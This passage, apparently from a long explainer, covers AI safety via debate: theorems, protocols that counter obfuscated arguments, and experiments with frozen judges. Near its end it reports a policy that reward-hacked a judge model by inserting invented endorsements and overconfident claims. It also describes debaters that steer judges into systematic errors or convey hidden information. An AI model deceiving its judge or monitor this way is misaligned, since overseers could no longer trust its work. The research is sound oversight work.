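The figures are the judge's accuracy on random pixels and the honest agent's win rate in debate. In the last column, the search tried all nine wrong digits for each image and counted a win for the liar if any of them fooled the judge. Even so, debate removed most of the judge's errors. The commitment mattered a great deal, because a liar that can change its answer doesn't have to defend any one of them.

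The 2018 experiment compared debate only with random pixels. A 2026 follow-up also tested consultancy, in which a single agent names an answer and chooses all the evidence for it. The follow-up used six sets of images and divided each image into 36 cells, of which the judge saw four. In some runs the judge was frozen, as in 2018. In others the judge kept learning. The agents chose the best cells against the current judge, the judge learned from the image's correct label, and the process repeated. These judges also saw the answer the first agent was defending.

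The table shows how often the first agent's answer was correct for two of the image sets. The clothing images had been altered to remove simple visual cues.

| Images | Judge | Single agent | Best debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Frozen | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Handwritten digits | Trained | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| Clothing, altered | Frozen | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| Clothing, altered | Trained | 75.5% | 76.2% |

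With a frozen judge, debate outperformed a single agent by 5 to 23 percentage points across the six sets. With trained judges, the advantage almost disappeared. The most likely explanation is that a single agent finds rare combinations of cells that fool a frozen judge, and a second debater stops it from reaching them. A judge that has learned how agents select evidence is harder to fool, so the second debater helps less.

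A much simpler method also protected the frozen judge. It averaged the judge's scores over all 58,905 possible selections of four cells and chose the answer with the highest average. This method did about as well as debate, which at full strength ended between 4.0 points below and 1.8 points above it. These experiments therefore give little evidence that debate helped for the reason given in the theorem.

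These experiments don't count strongly against the theorem, though, because they mainly limited what the judge could see, whereas the theorem concerns a judge with too little time to compute. Debate may help more when the judge has all the evidence but can't work through it. Training the judge also required correct labels, which developers wouldn't have for the questions that debate is meant to answer.

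### About 23 bits for a million gates

The 2018 theorem lets the judge read the whole debate, which may be very long. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) studied how much of it the judge has to read. They define a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, counting both the input and the debate, that the judge must inspect for the honest debater to be able to force the right verdict. They don't limit the length of the debate.

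If the input is n bits long, the problems that a judge can decide by reading O(log n) bits are exactly those in a class called PSPACE/poly. O(log n) means at most a constant multiple of log n, so doubling the length of the input adds only a fixed number of bits to the limit. PSPACE/poly is slightly larger than PSPACE because it also lets the computer use a polynomial amount of advice that depends on the input's length but not its content. A judge who reads this few bits can therefore decide every problem that a judge in the 2018 game could decide by reading the whole debate.

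The method is easiest to see with a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. Suppose Alice claims that a circuit outputs 0 for a given input:

1. She writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob either accepts these values or names one gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. If Alice's own record gives an output of 1, he can name the output gate instead.
3. The judge reads the number of the gate Bob has named, then its value and its two inputs, and checks that one gate.

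If the true output is 1 and Alice has written 0, at least one gate must be wrong, because correct gates working from the real input can't produce a wrong output. In a circuit with s gates, that gate's number takes log₂ s bits, and its value and inputs take three more, so the judge reads about log₂ s + 3 bits. Rounding log₂ s up, that is 23 bits for a million gates and only 33 for a billion.

To extend this to all of PSPACE/poly, Alice and Bob first hold a full 2018-style debate. The judge's check of that debate is a polynomial-time computation, which a circuit can represent. Alice writes out every gate in the circuit and Bob names a faulty one, so the judge doesn't have to run the whole check. If the check needs n³ gates, the judge reads about 3 log₂ n + 3 bits, or 33 for an input of 1,000 bits.

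The judge can't do much better than this. If the answer can depend on any one of a million input bits, the judge needs at least 20 looks. With 19, even choosing each bit in light of the earlier ones, the judge could reach at most 2^19 different bits, or about 524,000. Random spot checks help very little, since a judge who inspects bits at random and accepts a one-third chance of error still needs at least log₂ n − 3 looks at an n-bit input, or about 17 for a million bits.

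No person could rule on an argument from 23 bits, which is less than three letters of ordinary text, so the figure is not an estimate of human reading time. The result is relevant to people because the judge rules on one disputed step, however long the argument is. Alice still has to write out a million values, and the proof again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the number of bits stays this low when debaters have limited computing power or when some steps call for human judgement.

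### What a new case asks of the judge

Like recursive decomposition, debate can handle a new case made of familiar parts. The judge in the circuit game can rule on a new circuit because it only has to check one gate. Similarly, if a debater in training invents an argument that no judge has seen, a frozen judge could still decide the debate, provided its rulings on leaf questions are sound. A frozen reward model, by contrast, has to extrapolate to the whole of each new answer.

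Debate also seems to keep errors from accumulating across many leaf questions, because the judge rules on only one per debate. If the judge errs at random on 1% of leaf questions, only about 1% of verdicts will be wrong.

The debaters may need updates even if the judge does not. Irving and colleagues did not design debate to solve distribution shift, and they expect developers to need other methods as well. Buhl and colleagues, for example, rely on continued debate training during deployment.

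They also describe how individually sound rulings could support a false conclusion. A debater might use the same word in different senses in different sub-claims. For example, "the program passed its tests" might mean in one sub-claim that it ran without crashing, and in another that it gave correct results. A judge who sees only one of these sub-claims may rightly accept it without noticing that the meaning changed. Some protocols guard against this by letting one debater cross-examine the other.

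### Steering towards the judge's mistakes

The 1% figure assumes that the leaf question is typical, but the debaters choose it. Suppose the judge can tell whether any number from 1 to 100 is prime, except for 91 (7 × 13), which it takes for a prime. It is right on 99% of leaf questions. There are 25 primes in this range, but Alice claims 26 and counts 91 among them at every split. Only the ranges that contain 91 have false counts. Bob loses if he disputes any other range, and if he disputes these, the debate ends at 91, where the judge sides with Alice. Alice therefore always wins. If the judge instead made random errors on 1% of questions, she would win about 1% of the time.

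Bob could still win if the rules let him continue, because a judge who thinks 91 is prime can probably check that 7 × 13 = 91. If the debate can continue, a judge's wrong belief affects the result only when no further statement would correct it.

This judge would still have counted 26 primes after judging all 100 numbers. Irving separates two questions: whether the verdict would be safe if judges ruled on every branch of the tree, and whether training for debate reproduces that verdict. If people are systematically biased, even the full evaluation may fail, and stronger debaters will only reproduce its errors. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out over training, and consider good human judgement one of the hardest parts of their safety case to secure.

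*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from AISI, argues that people might be wrong about only 1% of ordinary questions, yet a trained debater could learn to produce strange questions that fall almost entirely within that 1%. The debater would then have shifted the distribution of leaf questions, and testing the judge on ordinary questions would not reveal this.

In the 2018 image experiment, the judge's mistakes were spread fairly widely over the ten digits when it saw random pixels, but the lies that succeeded in debate were concentrated on 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this was probably because the agents could reveal only pixels that belonged to the written digit. An honest agent therefore could not point to a blank spot where an 8 would have had a line.

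People are also open to this kind of influence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models write debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgement, using extra length, needless jargon, logical fallacies or an early claim that anchors later ones. Each of 369 people read one debate without having read the story and judged who the culprit was. The rewriting moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

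The manipulation could help either side, so it was unrelated to the truth. The estimated shift for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none of these shifts was statistically significant on its own. The effect may be larger than these techniques would produce on average, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that changed the verdict of at least one of six AI models. But nobody trained the debaters against human judges, and such training could uncover stronger techniques.

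The opponent's speeches also stayed the same after the rewriting, so the opponent could not point out the manipulation. In the debate proposal, exposing misleading arguments is the opponent's main job. The study shows that judges can be swayed when nobody answers the manipulation, but it does not show how much a good reply would reduce the effect.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a way to protect a debate from a limited number of bad rulings. Before the debate, Bob commits to a rule for overturning the judge's answers to at most a small share of questions, such as 1%. If Alice can still win, her case doesn't depend on any set of rulings that small. In the prime-counting game, Bob could overturn the ruling on 91 and defeat the false claim of 26 primes.

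Bob could also use this power dishonestly. If Alice truthfully claimed that there are 25 primes, he could overturn the correct ruling that 97 is prime and win, because an exact count depends on every number. Alice could still defend the weaker claim that there are at least 24 primes by leaving out whichever number Bob had chosen. The protection therefore works for conclusions that still hold when one ruling is overturned, but it makes the judge reject true claims that need every ruling to stand.

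A commenter on the proposal asked how anyone could measure the error rate on questions with no known answers. The reply was that larger teams with more expertise and more time could provide some evidence, or that developers might raise the allowance until debate stopped being useful and then lower it a little. Setting the allowance the second way would not show that it is safe.

Developers can at least see which leaf questions trained debaters produce, and could have experts with more time review a sample of the judge's rulings on them. They would have to repeat the review as training continued, because the debaters could move on to other questions. If the experts found a pattern of errors, developers would need to update the judge through instruction or retraining, or bar the debaters from using that kind of claim.

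Debaters would have some freedom even if every leaf ruling were right. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, examine a debater that has a second aim and chooses the winning argument that best serves that aim. For example, an agent asked whether a contract is valid could win with true statements selected to make the judge distrust one of the parties. In the protocol they analyse, a debater reports probabilities and the judge tolerates small inaccuracies, so the debater can shade each report slightly to convey information about an unrelated matter. The total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues suggest checking for discrepancies that persist from round to round, which limits this freedom but gives the judge more to do.

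## Protocols that stop a debater from hiding a flaw

In the prime-counting game, Bob could defeat Alice's false total because he could count the primes himself. Real AI systems lack the unlimited computing power that the 2018 theorem assumes, so they can't always find an opponent's error. If a dishonest debater can hide an error from its opponent, even a reliable judge may never get to rule on it.

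### An error that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates they ran about physics problems, with people arguing both sides. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easier physics question wrong. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even though both debaters knew that the conclusion was false. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

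Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a practical time. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. Bob knows that at least one of these two claims is false, but he can't tell which without learning something about the factors. He has to guess, and after each guess Alice splits the remaining range again.

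The same trick works in logic. To defend a false conclusion F, Alice picks a statement A that neither debater can settle, and claims both "A is true" and "if A is true, then F is true". The second claim is false if A is true, and the first is false if A is false, so exactly one is wrong, but Bob can't tell which. Alice can then split each claim in the same way with a new statement. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, one of which is false, and a judge who checks a claim at random has about a 0.1% chance of picking the false one.

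The judge can't distrust every long argument that nobody can fault, because some of them are correct. If Bob gives a long, correct proof that RSA-2048 has factors, Alice can reply that one of his steps must be wrong but that she doesn't know which. Whether or not the proof is flawed, the judge sees a long argument, one debater who trusts it, another who says it contains an error somewhere, and spot checks that nearly always pass. In the physics debates, honest arguments had reached about 30 claims when less than half of the tree was complete. On individual claims at the bottom of the tree, the debaters' stated probabilities differed by at most four percentage points, and a judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater.

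Barnes and Christiano don't expect the factoring example to defeat a debate, since an honest debater could explain that factoring is hard and that failing to find the error therefore proves little. They worried more about the physics arguments, which resembled honest ones. As far as they could tell, they could build such arguments for every physics question they were studying. However, they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors, so their evidence is a set of worked examples with no measured failure rate.

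The problem arises because the debaters have limited computing power, and more skilful debaters may still face it. An AI system may know an answer through patterns it has learned from many examples, but those patterns may not help it check an unfamiliar argument its opponent has built. The opponent creates this new case by choosing how to break down the question. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge could trust an argument only if a random search would expose its flaws, either because the argument is small or because it fails only when many of its steps are wrong.

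### Making the debater write everything out

The first answer to the problem was doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023. It is named for the two parties whose work it limits, the honest debater and the judge. In its basic form it works like the circuit game, with steps of reasoning in place of gates. Alice writes out all the work that led to her answer, and wherever that work calls for human judgement, she predicts what a person would say. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

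If the work takes T steps, the honest debater needs little more than T steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T. Alice can't hide an error behind a hard question, because she has to write out the answer in steps that Bob can check one at a time. To claim that RSA-2048 has no factor below X, she would have to write out every division, and there are far too many.

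The guarantee covers any question whose answer a person could check by reading the complete record, given enough time. It also covers questions where Alice first has to find something, such as a plan, if she can write out a full justification for it.

People often disagree, so a second version treats each human judgement as a random draw. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice reviews the studies. She excludes one study and predicts that 75% of people would agree that its method is clearly flawed. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

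This version works well only when small errors in the predictions have a small effect on the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this effect with a number K. If no prediction is off by more than one percentage point, the chance of a given final answer changes by less than K points. K is small when the result is an average of many yes-or-no answers, but large when the result is whether the number of yes answers is odd, because changing any one answer reverses it. The honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, and repetition can raise that rate. The number of human judgements grows with K² but does not depend on T. Even with K = 1, the constants in the published protocol call for about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. Those constants are there to make the proof work, and a practical version would need much smaller ones.

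The larger drawback is the length of the record. To train a coding agent this way, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of her code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that an AI system may reach an answer quickly with methods it learned in training, while a version of the reasoning that people could follow might be as long as the training data.

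Alice could save work by writing a short record in her own terms and expanding only the step that Bob disputes. If her answer takes 1,000 steps and each expands into 1,000 steps that a person can check, she would write 2,000 steps instead of a million. But her short record may contain claims that neither debater can settle, which would allow obfuscated arguments again.

The same post explores a way for Bob to expose such claims. In the factoring case, he could multiply two primes of his own and ask a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate about the factors of the result. If the copy claimed that there was no factor in a range that contained one of his primes, he could prove it wrong. This requires Bob to make up problems that look just like the disputed ones but whose answers he secretly knows. For some problems, including certain puzzles built on cryptographic functions, nobody can efficiently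 make even one such example. The post gives no general rule for when the method works.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer require Bob to find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks down the question, and Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives the probability that the claim is true.
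2. Alice says whether his estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability to each possible combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. If the new estimates imply a different probability for the original claim, Alice gains if the difference is in the direction she named and loses if it is in the other direction.
5. Alice picks a sub-claim, and they repeat the process from step 2 until the sub-claim is small enough to judge directly. The judge's ruling then replaces Bob's new estimates.

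Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice also receives a small initial reward, which is larger on average when Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer. The stakes grow each round, so the judge's ruling counts most.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten sub-claims. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says this and gives each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true. His estimates are consistent with the original claim being false, so Alice gains nothing by challenging their consistency. If she takes one sub-claim to the judge and argues that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 if it is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. To do better, she would have to know which sub-claim was false.

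A dishonest Bob can misuse this freedom to doubt. Suppose Alice makes 100 true sub-claims, all of which her conclusion needs, and Bob insists that exactly one is false. He is then certain that a true conclusion is false, although his estimate for each sub-claim is only one percentage point too low, and Alice can gain just 0.01 by taking one to the judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require a true argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, however the errors are related. When a conclusion needs all 100 sub-claims to hold, ρ is 100.

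Alice can lose with a true argument if every breakdown she can find is unstable. An honest Bob can still win against false arguments, stable or not. The protocol gives up some true answers for the sake of safety, and training should push Alice to look for stable arguments. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem false. Three researchers found and corrected the error and joined the paper as authors.

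The guarantee against a dishonest Alice has two further limits. First, it is only that for each strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who does well against it. The corresponding outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. Second, the proof builds Bob by repeatedly correcting his estimates wherever Alice could tell them from the truth, which nobody can do in practice because each correction requires the true answers. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists and isn't much larger than Alice, provided there are few sub-claims. The limit on his size includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q sub-claims, or about a billion for ten.

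If training changes Alice's strategy, a Bob who did well against the old one may fail against the new one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. The human judge can stay the same, but Bob, the critic, has to keep up with Alice as she changes.

The guarantee is also an average over a given mix of questions. In the equilibrium, with ρ = 4 and three levels of splitting, the theorem guarantees correct answers to more than 95% of questions only if Alice can find a stable breakdown, and answer every sub-claim in it, on all but about one question in 25,600. Even then, the remaining questions could include those where a wrong answer does the most harm.

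### Checking the structure of the argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same class of stable problems with a simpler game. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob can either show that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors in the sub-claims, and she loses at once, or pick one sub-claim to pursue. After d rounds of splitting, the judge checks the single claim that remains.

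In their example, an AI agent has done some social science research, and Alice defends one of its statistical assumptions. The debaters have agreed that the assumption is justified if a majority of the published papers support it. Alice says that two thirds do. If the assumption is in fact unjustified, the true share is no more than half, so she has misreported at least one sixth of all the papers. If Bob randomly picks one of the papers she counted as supportive, his chance of catching a misreported one is at least (1/6)/(2/3), or 1/4.

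Alice counts 66 of 99 papers in favour. If the truth is 49 or fewer, at least 17 of the 66 are misreported, and Bob catches one 26% of the time by picking from the 66 at random. He doesn't need to know which papers are misreported or be able to judge a paper himself. Because he picks at random, how well Alice has hidden her errors makes no difference.

Suppose Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support her. One misreported paper would overturn the conclusion, and checking one of the 50 at random would find it only 2% of the time. Under the rules, Bob can point this out and win. He would win even if Alice's count were correct, so when the evidence is this closely balanced, the protocol rejects a true claim unless Alice can find a sturdier argument for it.

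Li and colleagues use a quantity called fractional block sensitivity to extend the idea to any rule for combining sub-claims. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight, so that every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest total weight across all sub-claims that allows this. If he then picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of finding an error in a false argument. In the example with 66 papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 papers, each gets a weight of 1, and ρ is 50. The sensitivity equals the smallest ρ for which an argument is ρ-stable in the prover-estimator protocol.

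The calculation is easy for a majority rule because every supporting paper counts equally. For an irregular rule, Bob may have to consider up to 2^q combinations of errors among q sub-claims, so the protocol still works best with short lists or simple rules.

If Alice's original answer is false, each run has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of ending with the judge catching her, where d is the number of levels. Suppose each paper's reliability depends on 99 smaller claims, and each of those on 99 more, with two thirds in favour at every level. With three levels and ρ = 4, the chance is at least 1/64 per run, so about 190 runs give a 95% chance of catching her at least once. Each run uses one human judgement, while an exhaustive check would take 970,299 (99³). A judge who stopped at each level after confirming 50 claims would still need 125,000 (50³).

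The saving depends on both the sensitivity and the depth. The table gives the approximate number of runs needed for a 95% chance of catching a false answer.

| How the sub-claims support the conclusion | ρ | 3 levels | 5 levels | 10 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A majority is enough, and Alice says all are true | 2 | 23 | 95 | 3,100 |
| A majority is enough, and Alice says two thirds are true | 4 | 190 | 3,100 | 3.1 million |
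| Ten sub-claims must all be true | 10 | 3,000 | 300,000 | 30 billion |

In the last row, ten levels of ten sub-claims contain 10 billion leaf questions. Checking all of them once would take less work than 30 billion random runs and would be certain to catch the error.

### A guarantee that does not depend on the opponent

Bob's instructions in this protocol are the same whatever Alice does, so he doesn't have to learn anything new if she learns a new way to mislead. Honest play is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best against every opponent. An honest Alice with a sufficiently stable argument wins every run, and an honest Bob has at least his 1/ρ^d chance on each false answer, not just on average. Li and colleagues expect training towards such an outcome to be more stable than towards a Stackelberg equilibrium.

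A fixed critic and a frozen judge can therefore deal with new arguments, as long as the agreed rule for combining sub-claims is correct and the judge rules correctly on the final claims. The rule fails if, for example, most papers in a field share the same mistake. An accurate count of them then supports a false conclusion, and Bob has nothing to object to.

Repeated runs make this second assumption more demanding. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true claims, an honest Alice has about an 85% chance of losing at least one of 190 runs, so a single loss would no longer prove that Alice lied. A dishonest Alice would lose about 2.5% of runs and an honest one 1%, and telling these rates apart with 95% confidence would take roughly 800 runs. More runs would not help if Alice can choose sub-claims that the judge reliably gets wrong.

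### Why about ρ^d looks are unavoidable

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better under the same conditions. They treat human judgement as a black box, so anyone can see its answers to questions but not how it reaches them. The judge sees the whole tree of claims, works with an honest Bob, may question Alice without limit, and can choose each leaf question in light of the earlier answers. Even with these advantages, if every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and all the leaf questions are different, a judge who is wrong with a probability of at most ε must ask at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d leaf questions.

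With ρ = 4, three levels and a 5% error rate, a judge needs at least 58 questions, compared with about 190 in the protocol. The proof uses a random set of wrong answers that would overturn the conclusion, drawn so that each leaf question has at most a 1/64 chance of being in it. A judge who asks 32 questions therefore has at least a 50% chance of asking about none of the answers in the set, and then sees the same answers as if the conclusion were true.

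This limit comes from the number of queries an evaluator can make. It applies to a person, a reward model or a monitor, and it would hold even if the evaluator could reason forever about the answers it had. An evaluator with a query budget well below ρ^d will sometimes be unable to tell a true argument from a false one, however well it is trained.

The limit applies to the total number of questions that Bob and the judge ask. In doubly-efficient debate, the human judge checks only one step, but Bob, an AI system, first has to go through the whole record and predict what a person would say about each step. Bob therefore does the searching instead of the person, and the result depends on how well he predicts human judgement. The figure of 23 bits for a circuit of a million gates also relies on Bob's search, because it assumes that he has already found the faulty gate.

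### Structure that could beat the limit

To do better, an evaluator needs to know something about the judgements. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study two cases in which an AI system can prove its answer to a judge without an opponent. They want to avoid debate because it assumes that the two debaters are equally able and that one of them is truthful.

In the first case, the result stays the same even if a small share of the human answers is wrong, so the judge can check a random sample. If more than 1% of the answers must be wrong to change the result, about 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding an error when there are that many, whether there are 10,000 answers or 10 million. In practice, later questions may depend on earlier answers, and the system could change its answers once it knew which ones the judge would check. Chen and colleagues prevent this by making it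 commit to its answers in advance with a checksum, a short code computed from the whole list. This kind of robustness is a special case of low sensitivity, so it doesn't contradict the limit of Li and colleagues, but it shows that a stable argument may not need a second debater.

The limit does not apply in the second case, where the answers follow a low-degree polynomial, a formula that adds up products of a few variables. Two different formulas of this kind agree on only a small share of inputs, so a false one is wrong almost everywhere. A check at one random input will probably expose it, and Chen and colleagues' protocol needs only one query. A standard conversion can put a database into this form. This could help a judge verify work that draws on a large collection of documents, but nobody has a formula like this for human judgement.

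Another way past the limit would be to examine the judge's procedure instead of treating it as a black box. Classical results on interactive proofs do this when the procedure is a known program, but Li and colleagues consider it implausible for people, since it would require reading the code behind a person's judgement. Developers do have a reward model's code, but a proof about that code would establish only what the model's verdict is, and the verdict could still be wrong.

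Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs mechanically, for sub-claims that depend on every detail, and debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. The number of human checks no longer matters for the mechanically checked part, although someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the developers intended.

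### Does agents' work break down this stably?

The evidence for all three protocols is mathematical, and none of it measures how sensitive real agents' work is to individual flaws. Their examples suggest that this sensitivity varies a good deal within a single project. A conclusion drawn from many studies can survive several mistakes, but a single step, such as trying hundreds of subgroups and reporting the most surprising result, may be enough to spoil the same project.

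Software often has the second kind of structure. Suppose all 2,000 functions in a program must work, and Alice supports each one with ten tests. The debaters agree that a function works if a majority of its tests are valid and pass, and Alice claims that every test is valid and passes. The sensitivity is 2,000 at the first level and 2 at the second, so Bob's chance of catching a single broken function is 1/4,000 per run. He would need about 12,000 runs for a 95% chance of catching it, even though there are only 20,000 tests. Adding tests makes the verdict on each function less sensitive to a few bad tests, but the program still needs every function to work.

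Claims that something is absent are especially fragile. "No part of this code sends data outside the company" is false if a single line does so, and one line is all an agent would need to steal data. Under the protocol of Li and colleagues, Alice could defend such a claim line by line only if the developers set the permitted sensitivity as high as the number of lines. She might find a sturdier argument, for example that the code runs on a machine with no network connection, as several independent checks confirm. In that case, restricting what the agent can do would have made its work easier to judge.

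An agent's tests tend to share its blind spots, which can make its work look more stable than it is. All ten tests of a function may be valid and pass even though the function is broken. In that case Alice hasn't misreported anything, and the flaw is in the rule that a function works if its tests pass. The sensitivity calculation is meaningful only if someone first notices that the tests are not independent.

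Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no supporting argument that is small or robust enough. Developers could start to test this without training debaters. They could take finished projects with known faults, have an agent break down the claim that each project is sound, and calculate the sensitivity at every level. They would also need to check whether the known faults appear as false sub-claims, because sampling can't find a fault that the breakdown leaves out.

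## Training against a frozen judge, with and without a critic

Theorems about debate describe what happens when both debaters play well and the judge rules correctly on the last disputed claim. Only experiments can show whether language models learn to play that way and whether a judge can use what they write.

In most early experiments, models debated without being trained to do so. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a common design. The debaters have read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, the judge has not, and the debaters can show the judge verified quotations. Researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped judges who could not see the text. In Google DeepMind's tests the same year,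 debate helped much less on mathematics, coding and logic questions that the judge could read in full. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that some of the earlier gains came from showing judges evidence they lacked, rather than from helping them reason about evidence they had.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the first clear gain from training the debaters, by having copies of one model debate each other. However, the researchers assigned the answers those debaters had to defend, and half of them were wrong. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues published an experiment closer to the 2018 proposal. They let the model choose its own answers and tested whether a critic would improve them.

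### One model in two roles

The policy was comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with an update budget of zero. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. The judge itself solved 66.7% of the validation problems. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of training the judge was assessing a model that was better at mathematics than it was.

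Kenton and colleagues compared four kinds of training:

- **No critic:** The judge's votes on the policy's solution determine the reward.
- **Debate:** The same policy, with a different prompt, also writes a critique of the solution. The judge reads both. If the solver's reward is r, the critic's is 1 − r.
- **Debate with a rebuttal:** The solver replies to the critique before the judge votes.
- **Known answers:** A program compares the final answer with the reference answer, and there is no judge. This gives an approximate ceiling.

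For each training example, the researchers chose one turn of a debate, kept the earlier turns fixed and sampled several versions of the chosen turn. They played each resulting debate to the end and used the rewards to identify which version worked best. Neither the judge nor the opponent could see a role's private reasoning. After training, developers would keep only the solver's first answer from the debate.

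The judge could read the whole visible solution, so its query budget was not especially tight. The new cases were new solutions to familiar kinds of problem.

### Measuring whether the judge still works

A judge's accuracy can look acceptable after the judge has stopped being useful. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. Early in training, the judge accepts 63 of the correct solutions and 9 of the incorrect ones. Later, it accepts 68 correct solutions and 27 incorrect ones. Its accuracy has fallen from 84% to 71%, only one point above the 70% it would score by accepting everything.

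Kenton and colleagues therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the verdicts follow the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right solutions that it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. In the example, the MCC falls from 0.61 to 0.15. It would fall about as far, to 0.16, if a critic persuaded the judge to reject nearly everything and accept only 10 of the right solutions and one of the wrong ones. The team defined reward hacking as a decline in the MCC during training.

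### A slightly higher peak that lasts much longer

The table gives the highest accuracy the policy reached on validation problems.

| Training | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Training with known answers scored 77.30%, training with debate 74.74%, and training with the judge alone 72.63%. Debate therefore recovered 2.11 of the 4.67 percentage points between the judge alone and known answers, or about 45%, which is the team's headline result.

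That percentage is uncertain because it comes from only three runs without a critic, four with a critic and one with known answers. If the true known-answer peak were 75.85%, the bottom of its 95% interval, the same two-point gain would be about 66% of the gap. The calculation also treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent, which the team acknowledges overstates the certainty of its figures.

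The results after the peak matter more. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the judge's MCC and the policy's accuracy fell. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with frozen reward models. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

The peak figures also favour training without a critic, because the researchers used the reference answers to find each run's best point. Without those answers, a developer could easily train for too long and end up below 72.6%, whereas a debate run that goes on too long ends up near its peak.

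### How the solver fooled the judge

Without a critic, the solver learned to write reassuring comments in the voice of the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. It also claimed high confidence, took unjustified shortcuts and declared problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and increasingly repeated the solver's own steps.

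In one example, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a pile during the day, and a secretary types the top one whenever there is time. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The solver assumed that letter 9 would always come first, so it counted only which of letters 1 to 7 might be left, and answered 2^7 = 128. But letter 9 might arrive later in the afternoon or have been typed before lunch. If k of the first seven letters are left, letter 9 can go in any of k + 1 places or be missing, which gives 704 orders. After the error, the solution included several invented endorsements, one of them from a critic, though that run had no critic. The judge accepted the solution.

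Tricks like this spread easily because they don't depend on the problem. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, policies learned faster but generalised less well to new problems. Generalisation fell much more for policies trained on known answers than for those trained on the judge's votes. Their explanation is that the same weakness in a judge can be exploited on almost any question, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to each. Training on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could therefore corrupt a policy's answers to many others.

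Two simpler remedies made things worse. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, the policy learned to exploit it even faster. When the solver had to write short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and later fell further, possibly because the format interfered with the solver's mathematics.

### How good the frozen judge has to be

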